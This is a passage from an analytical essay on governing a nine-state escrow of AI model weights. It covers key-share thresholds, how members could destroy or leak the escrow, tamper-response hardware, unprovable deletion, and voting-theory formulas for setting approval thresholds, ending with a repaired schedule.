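Members can also cut off a user without suspending anything. If a grant lasts 30 days and renewal takes five approvals, five states can end it by not replying, or two if three others are unreachable. They don't have to give a reason, and the limits on suspension don't apply.

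Patell and Guest describe a similar rule in the 2015 UN Security Council resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. Any party to the nuclear deal could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, even if every other member wanted them to stay lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

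An escrow could reverse the default, so that a grant continued on the same terms unless five states objected, even if some members were unreachable. But a host that blocked messages could then prolong a grant that the others wanted to end. As a compromise, the machine could renew each grant once automatically and require five approvals for any later renewal. A user would get 30 days to prepare for losing access, and a host could gain no more than 30 days by hiding objections.

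### How two states can destroy the escrow

If only the nine members hold shares of the key, and eight shares are needed to reconstruct it, any two members can destroy the escrow by erasing their shares, even though the draft requires seven approvals to destroy it. In general, when m of n shares are needed, any n − m + 1 holders can do this.

No way of dividing the key among the members would solve this. Suppose only the n member states hold shares of the key, and the smallest group that can rebuild it has r states. Any r − 1 states are too few, so the key is lost if the other n − r + 1 erase their shares. The smallest group that can release the weights and the smallest that can destroy them therefore add up to at most n + 1. For nine states that is 10, but the draft's thresholds of 8 and 7 add up to 15. To enforce both, the founders need something outside the members' control, such as a machine.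 A written rule can make unauthorised erasure a punishable breach, but it cannot restore the key.

Members can also destroy an escrow by accident. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research annulled its election because one of three trustees had lost a key and decrypting the votes required all three keys. According to heise online's *WTF*, the association had considered collusion between two trustees a much greater risk than locking itself out. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the new election would need only two of the three keys. That protects the result against one lost key, but it lets two trustees collude, which the association had wanted to prevent.

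### What backups change

A state can guard against accidents by keeping a spare copy of its share, but it can still erase both copies, so a spare protects the other members only if someone else holds it. For example, nine states could form a circle, with each giving a readable copy of its share to the next. Destroying the escrow would then take three neighbouring states instead of two. But every state would hold two shares, so four states could together hold eight different shares, enough to open the weights. Encrypting each copy so that only the state it came from can unlock it would prevent this, but that state could then refuse to unlock it.

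The members can also replace a lost share. Under an 8-of-9 split, the eight remaining shares determine the ninth. Shoup (2025) presents a simple scheme that can help committees of up to about 13 parties reissue their shares periodically. If each state had a 1 percent chance per year of losing its share, the chance of losing the escrow within ten years would be about 21 percent without replacement and 3 percent if lost shares were replaced every year. Replacement does not help if two states deliberately erase their shares together. A spy who successfully impersonates a member could also use the replacement process to obtain a valid share.

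In the earlier design, the machine and any five members can recover the weights, and any eight members can do so without the machine. The host state can destroy the machine and erase its own recovery share, after which one more state can make the weights unrecoverable. Copies of the machine in other countries make this harder, but they also increase the risk of a break-in. If each machine had a 2 percent chance per year of being broken into, the chance of a break-in at one or more of three machines would be almost 6 percent per year.

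| Arrangement | Smallest group able to destroy the escrow | Added risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One share each, split 8-of-9 | 2 | None |
| Each state keeps a spare of its own share | 2 | Two places to steal each share |
| Each state gives a readable spare to a neighbour | 3 | Four states can hold eight shares |
| One machine, with recovery shares | 2 including the host, otherwise 5 | One machine to attack |
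| Machines in three countries, with recovery shares | The 3 hosts, otherwise 5 | Three machines to attack |

More than five machines would add risk without making destruction any harder, because five members can always erase their shares.

### Erasing the key

If the members agree to destroy the escrow, the quickest method is cryptographic erasure, which erases the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* notes that this typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the storage device.

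The method works only if the owner encrypted the data before storing it and erases every copy of the key. In the draft, NIST warned against relying on it when someone has backed up or escrowed the keys, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where they were kept. Nine governments guarding their shares in secret could hardly have that confidence in one another. NIST says the final version, published that September, clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

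Erasing the key does not change the encrypted files, so nobody can confirm the erasure by inspecting them. The members should also delete the files, in case someone later breaks the encryption or finds a forgotten copy of the key.

### Why nobody can prove that no copy survives

Even perfect erasure of the key does not affect copies of the weights that were never in the escrow. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training normally spreads many copies of a model across different chips and saves many versions along the way. Tamper-proof logs of the training would not rule out other copies, because someone could extract the weights by measuring the hardware from outside, and the developer could do this more easily than a stranger. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem.

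If the members destroyed the escrow because the model was dangerous, they would have to keep watching for hidden copies. Barnett recommends monitoring the developer's use of AI chips in such cases, but warns that the weights may have leaked before monitoring began. Hidden copies are hard to find because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.

Because deletion can't be proven, some members also have a bad reason to vote for destruction. A state with a secret copy would lose nothing and could become the only member able to use the model. The developer's home government might be in the same position if the developer kept the original weights.

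The holder of a key share can normally copy it before erasing it. *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Raizes, 2024) describes a partial remedy, which is to encode the shares in quantum states. A holder can then destroy the useful information with a particular measurement, and the result is a certificate that the dealer can check. With a threshold of 5, a thief who had taken four shares and provably deleted two could steal two more and still not learn the secret.

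The dealer in that scheme has to distribute quantum states. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) reduces this burden by letting the recipient produce the quantum share through ordinary communication. Members would still have to preserve a fragile quantum state for years, which is far beyond any quantum memory demonstrated publicly. A certificate would also cover only the share, not a key members had already rebuilt or weights someone had already copied.

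### Destruction without a vote

Voting is too slow to stop someone cutting into the machine. Even with its signers on alert, Arbitrum's council took 40 minutes to collect signatures, while Petrie and Aarne expect tamper sensors to respond in about a millisecond. Some sensors could detect a break in a fine conductive mesh around the hardware by measuring the mesh's electrical properties. Others could detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. When a sensor detects an attack, the machine erases its keys and data. A battery keeps the sensors working if the host disconnects the power.

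*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a design that needs no battery. The machine encrypts its secrets with a key that it calculates from measurements of its own enclosure, so damage to the enclosure changes the measurements and the key is lost. This protects the secrets even while the machine is off. But Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key can take seconds, so a running machine would still need active sensors to counter some attacks.

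They also think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. AI chips are particularly hard to enclose because each can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the coolant has to pass through or along the protective wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identifies the fast connections between chips as a similar difficulty.

More sensitive detection causes more false alarms. If 100 sensors could each trigger erasure, and each gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years, the machine would erase itself needlessly about once a decade. The host could also set off a sensor on purpose. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the main processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, but someone with physical access could still trigger it, for example by drilling into the machine.

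Patell and Guest examine false triggers in a related proposal, in which a country's key assets would automatically lock or self-destruct if it attacked another state. They say that faking an attack may be easier than hiding one from physical sensors. They also expect that the more states could lose, the more certain they will want to be that a rival cannot fake the trigger. An error would do less harm if it locked the assets for a fixed time than if it destroyed them.

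An escrow could match its response to the evidence in the same way. If a machine lost contact with the members, it could lock itself, since a broken cable might be the cause. If someone breached its enclosure, the machine could erase its part of the key and any weights in its memory. The recovery shares and the machines elsewhere would survive, so after a false alarm the members would lose one machine but not the model. Aarne and Petrie propose testing the self-disabling mechanism on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. An escrow with only three machines would have to build extra ones for its members to attack in tests.

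Sensors are less useful if soldiers surround the site but have not yet touched the machine, so two inspectors from rival members could have the power to erase its secrets by hand. An attacker who wanted to keep the weights would then have to reach the machine before the inspectors could act. This power should also be limited to that one machine, because the inspectors might panic or their governments might order them to act without cause.

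## How high should each threshold be?

The founders chose the figures in the draft schedule by intuition, with no particular reason to require 8 approvals instead of 7 for a plaintext release, or 5 instead of 6 for an inference grant. Economists and voting theorists have studied how to set such thresholds since the 1960s, and their methods give rough numbers for an escrow.

### Harm and delay

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) consider a person choosing a voting rule to live under, who must weigh external costs against decision costs. External costs are the harm from decisions that other people make against the person's wishes. They fall as the rule requires more approvals and disappear at unanimity, because everyone can then veto whatever would hurt them. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, plus the value of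 good proposals that never pass. They rise with each extra approval required. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Suppose a state in the nine-member escrow wants an inference grant. With a threshold of 5, it needs the votes of four of the other eight states, so if one demands a favour in return, it can ask another. With a threshold of 8, it can do without only one of them, and with 9 it needs them all, so any of them can insist on a favour. Buchanan and Tullock think such bargaining would make agreement almost impossible in a large group. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, adds that a rational person would always choose unanimity if there were no decision costs.

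These costs differ between decisions, so Buchanan and Tullock recommend different rules. They would require near-unanimity for decisions that can take away people's rights or property, and fewer approvals for ordinary public business. For example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of one plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. A plaintext release, which is permanent, resembles the zoning change, while an inference grant that expires in a month is closer to ordinary business.

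The method may not give a single answer. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that several thresholds can be equally good, and that the lowest total cost can lie at an extreme, such as unanimity.

This theory also assumes that people do not know which side of future votes they will be on, which is a bigger problem for an escrow. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where people can predict lasting coalitions and one coalition starts out ahead. Governments usually know who their allies are. A state with its own frontier model can also predict that it will seldom need inference from the escrow, so it may insist on a high threshold.

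### What each extra approval achieves

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of the nine states judges every proposal independently and approves an improper one with probability 0.2. As in the earlier example, each state fails to approve a proper proposal with probability 0.1, either through bad judgment or because nobody was available to sign. With a threshold of 5, an improper proposal passes only if at least five states approve it.

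| Approvals needed | Improper proposal passes | Proper proposal fails | How many times worse a wrongful approval must be to justify the last approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 0.09% | 1/80 |
| 6 | 0.31% | 0.83% | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.031% | 5.3% | 16 |
| 8 | 0.0019% | 22.5% | 584 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 61.3% | 21,000 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes wrongful approval about 1,000 times rarer and wrongful refusal about 250 times more common. Going from 7 to 8 stops about 29 more of every 100,000 improper proposals, but also blocks about 17,200 more of every 100,000 proper ones. If proper and improper proposals are equally frequent, as the last column assumes, the eighth approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does at least 584 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Each further approval multiplies that figure by 36.

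Some of these refusals are only delays, since a state that could not sign today may sign tomorrow. If absence caused every failure and absences were independent from day to day, a proper proposal that needed 8 approvals would fail three days in a row only about 1 percent of the time. A high threshold therefore does less harm to decisions that can wait.

Waiting does not help if the missing states oppose the action. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarised parliament in which proposals need two thirds of the votes and no party has that many seats. Once there are enough independent legislators, the approval rate collapses. An escrow with two rival blocs and several unaligned states could have the same problem, even if each state would approve many of the proposals.

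### A formula for the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how well the members judge, how often proposals are improper and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) combines these in one formula.

Let each of n members judge correctly with probability r, whether the proposal is proper or improper. If k members approve and n − k refuse, the probability of that pattern is r^k (1 − r)^(n−k) for a proper proposal and (1 − r)^k r^(n−k) for an improper one. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength of the evidence in favour:

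(r / (1 − r))^(2k − n)

The members should approve if this is at least λ, which is the product of two numbers. One is the odds, before anyone votes, that approval would be wrong. The other is the cost of a wrongful approval divided by the cost of a wrongful refusal. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the threshold:

k ≥ n/2 + ln(λ) / (2 ln(r / (1 − r)))

For a plaintext release, the founders might put the odds at 10 to 1 against approval and judge a wrongful release 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which makes λ 10,000. With nine members and r = 0.8, the formula gives 4.5 + 9.21 / 2.77, or about 7.8, so the threshold is 8. The threshold would be 7 if λ were 100 and 5 if λ were 1.

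| λ, for nine members who are right 80% of the time | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 4 | 5 |
| 4 to 64 | 6 |
| 64 to 1,024 | 7 |
| 1,024 to 16,384 | 8 |
| 16,384 to 262,144 | 9 |
| Above 262,144 | None: never approve |

The founders can use rough estimates for λ, because it must change by a factor of 16 to move the threshold by one. But they need to know how accurately the members judge. With λ at 10,000, members who are right 90 percent of the time need a threshold of seven. If they are right 70 percent of the time, even nine approvals are not enough evidence.

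In such cases, Nitzan and Paroush conclude that the decision-maker should ignore the votes. For an escrow, that would mean building a machine with no command for releasing the weights.

*The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalised earlier results of this kind. The general approach can handle members who recognise proper proposals better than improper ones, like the states in the first table. For those states, λ of 1, 100 and 10,000 gives thresholds of 6, 7 and 8. The threshold for λ = 1 is higher than before because these states approve a little too readily.

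If some members judge better than others, they should have more votes under Nitzan and Paroush's theorem. A member who is right 95 percent of the time should have about twice the weight of one who is right 80 percent, and seven times the weight of one who is right 60 percent. But nine governments are unlikely to agree on who deserves the extra votes.

### Allies and interested parties

The formula assumes that members judge independently and want the same outcome. If five of the nine states are allies that always vote alike, they act as one judge with five votes. If this bloc approves one improper proposal in five, the error rate assumed earlier for a single state, a threshold of 5 lets improper proposals pass 20 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when all nine states are independent. With a threshold of 8, they pass 0.54 percent of the time, nearly 290 times as often as with independent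 states. The higher threshold still helps a great deal, because at least three of the four other states must make the same mistake as the bloc.

A state that wants the weights for itself may approve a release whether or not it is safe, so its vote gives no evidence about safety. If five states vote this way and the other four are each right 80 percent of the time, a unanimous vote is evidence of only 4^4, or 256, to 1. That is far below the 10,000 in the example, so no threshold for nine equal votes would be high enough.

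Self-interest can distort refusals too. A state with a comparable model might refuse every release to keep its advantage. The other eight would then all have to agree to reach a threshold of 8.

The formula also misstates the effect of new members. It adds a fixed number to half the membership, so for λ = 10,000 it gives 8 of 9 but only 10 of 12. This assumes that the three new members judge independently. If a coalition admitted them for their votes, the threshold would have to be 11 of 12 for any two members to still be able to block an action.

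Even members with identical aims may not vote according to their own judgment. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) shows that it is rational for all of them to do so only if the threshold is the best available for that group. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are one approval short of the threshold. If the best threshold for nine states is 7 but the founders choose 9, a doubtful state's vote matters only when all eight others approve. Eight approvals are strong evidence against its own doubt, so it should approve anyway. If every doubtful state reasons this way, unanimity provides much less protection than it appears to. States could reduce this problem by discussing their evidence before they vote, a step the model leaves out.

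### Rules for changing the rules

Members can also vote to change a threshold, as California's voters did in 2000. School bond and tax measures needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority was enough to change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55 percent and passed with 53.4 percent, which would not have been enough to approve a school bond under the old rule or the new one.

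In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) ask which voting rules would survive a vote to change them. They describe a constitution as a pair of numbers (s, S), where ordinary business takes s approvals and changing s takes S approvals. The pair is self-stable if, for every alternative to s, fewer than S members prefer the alternative. Members will not vote to replace a self-stable rule, though it may not be a good one.

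In this model, members choose the rule before they know what they will want in particular votes. Each knows only how likely it is to favour a proposal, and wants to get its way as often as possible. If all members are equally likely to favour proposals, they all prefer a simple majority, even if they are all very cautious. Members disagree about the rule when some expect to favour proposals more often than others.

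For example, seven of the nine states might almost always want inference grants approved, while the other two almost never do. If a grant has only four supporters, they almost certainly all belong to the seven, so each of the seven has about a 57 percent chance of being one of them. All seven would therefore like such grants to pass, and would vote to lower the threshold from 5 to 4. They have enough votes to do this if changing the threshold takes seven approvals.

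If eight of the nine states almost always favour grants, each of the eight has slightly less than a 50 percent chance of being among the supporters when exactly four states support a grant, so the eight prefer to keep the threshold at 5. Barberà and Jackson prove a general result: with an odd number of members, a simple majority for ordinary business is always self-stable if changing it takes every member or every member but one. For nine states, the pairs are (5, 9) and (5, 8). If fewer votes can change the threshold, stability depends on what the members want.

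The draft schedule lets six states re-key with new thresholds, so its pair for inference is (5, 6). Six states that expect to want more grants than the others could therefore lower the inference threshold. Requiring eight states for both rule changes and re-keying with new thresholds would make the inference threshold self-stable in the model.

Requiring unanimity to change the release threshold would not guarantee its stability. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) shows that some high thresholds can be unstable even under that rule. For example, suppose nine states form three groups of three, each proposed release has the support of two groups, and every pair of groups is equally likely. With a threshold of 8, no release passes, so a state gets its way only when it opposes the release, which is a third of the time. With a threshold of 6, every release passes,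 and each state gets its way two thirds of the time. All nine states would therefore vote to lower the threshold from 8 to 6.

This result assumes that each state cares equally about winning and losing. If an unwanted release harms a state more than twice as much as a wanted one benefits it, all nine states in the example would keep the threshold of 8. Members are therefore least likely to change the release threshold when a release could badly harm every one of them.

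Gafni also doubts that a separate rule for changing the rules gives much protection, because ordinary powers over budgets, appointments and emergencies can make that rule meaningless. In an escrow, if five states can appoint the machine's engineers, they might be able to change its code without the eight votes a code change requires. The founders should therefore require as many votes to appoint anyone with privileged access to the machine as to change the rules.

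A very high threshold for rule changes can lock in rules that most members want to change. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* illustrates this with seven legislators arranged along a line by what they prefer. Requiring six of them to agree, instead of five, widens the range of provisions that nobody can change. In the escrow, nine states might each want a different maximum length for a grant, from 10 days to 90 in steps of 10. If changing the limit takes 6 approvals, any existing limit from 40 to 60 days is stuck. If it takes 8, that range widens to 20 to 80 days.

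*How to Amend a Constitution?* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2021) warns that if amendment is too hard, people may stop seeing the rules as legitimate, or even revolt. Gafni recalls that the Articles of Confederation required all 13 American states to agree, and that the Constitution, which needed only nine, soon replaced them. States that could not change an escrow's rules might leave, or try to copy the weights. With a threshold of 5 for inference, 8 and 9 are both self-stable thresholds for rule changes, so this risk is a reason to choose 8.

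### A repaired schedule

These results suggest three numbers for the nine-state escrow.

| Action | Draft | Repaired | Blocking group after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext release | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Rule change, new code or new site | None given | 8 | 2 |
| Admission or removal of a member | 5 for admission | 8 | 2 |
| Re-keying with new holders or a new threshold | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Destruction | 7 | 8 | 2 |
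| Re-keying with the same holders and threshold | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Inference grant within fixed limits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Suspension beyond three days | None given | 5 | 5 |
| Suspension for up to three days | None given | 2 | 8 |

The threshold for plaintext release stays at 8. With λ at 10,000, both the formula and the error rates in the first table support this threshold. Requiring unanimity would make wrongful release even rarer, but any state could then demand concessions for its vote, and the collapse of one government could make a release impossible.

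The threshold for rule changes, admission, removal and re-keying with new holders rises to 8 because these actions can lead to release. The extra delay should usually be tolerable, since none of them has to happen within hours if the members can suspend the model first. A vote on membership should also reset the higher threshold, to 9 of 10 after an admission or 7 of 8 after a removal, so that any two members together can still block an action that requires it.

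The threshold for destruction is harder to set. The formula might support 7, since a mistaken destruction should do less harm than a mistaken release. But five states can keep a dangerous model suspended for as long as they agree, so destroying it is rarely urgent. A threshold of 8 gives more protection against a mistaken or dishonest vote, although members could still erase their key shares without a vote.

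Inference needs only 5 approvals because the machine limits what a grant can give away. Most requests are also likely to be proper. If there are 20 proper requests for every improper one, the error rates in the first table favour 5 as long as a wrongful grant is no more than about nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Five is also the lowest number that prevents two separate groups of states from approving contradictory instructions.

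Routine re-keying can also have a threshold of five, as long as the machine confirms that every member has received a valid new share. Otherwise, five states could give new shares only to one another and leave the other four with useless ones.

Two states can start a short suspension, although the formula might seem to require more. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against danger, but ignoring a real danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Then λ is 1, which gives a threshold of 5. But the formula counts the seven states that have not raised an alarm as if they had looked and found nothing, when often they will have seen no evidence at all. If only two states have investigated, and each is right 80 percent of the time, two alarms are 16 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, well above the ratio of 1 needed.

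The two states then have three days to persuade three others. That may be tight, since Arbitrum's council needed nearly as long to fix the flaw it found in May 2026. Dropping the intermediate step, in which four states could extend a suspension to 14 days, simplifies the schedule but gives a worried minority less time. The founders could restore that step if they expect investigations to be slow.

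### The case for fewer thresholds

The estimates behind the formula are too rough to justify giving every action a slightly different threshold, even though the formula would often seem to support it. Buchanan and Tullock also note that using one rule for many activities can produce savings. An escrow would want those savings for three reasons.

Each separate number adds another chance of a configuration mistake. If each had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, nine numbers would include at least one error about 8.6 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for three. A wrong threshold for admission or re-keying could let a smaller coalition release the weights. Storing the number 8 once, and having all five of the most powerful actions refer to it, would keep their thresholds the same after later updates. An error in that number would affect all five actions, but nine governments could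 check it easily.

Having fewer thresholds also gives members less to argue about in an emergency. If a bug fix needed 6 approvals, a change to access controls 7 and a change to vote counting 8, the members would have to agree on which kind of change an urgent update was before they could approve it. The states that wanted the update would call it a bug fix to get the lowest threshold. Under the repaired schedule, all new code needs 8 approvals. Two states can suspend the model while the others inspect the update, and five can extend the suspension if the inspection takes longer.

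The founders would also have fewer routes to check, since a route between two actions with the same threshold gives a coalition no extra power. If all nine actions in the repaired table had different thresholds, there would be 36 pairs to examine. With three thresholds there are 23, and most are easy to dismiss. For example, a coalition cannot admit a member by suspending the model if the machine is working correctly. The founders can then concentrate on the difficult pairs, such as inference and release.

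Using the same threshold for every action would leave no pairs of thresholds to check, but it would make either release too easy or inference too hard, as a single shared key would. If that threshold were 8, a state that had found a dangerous use of the model would also have to persuade seven others before anyone could stop it.
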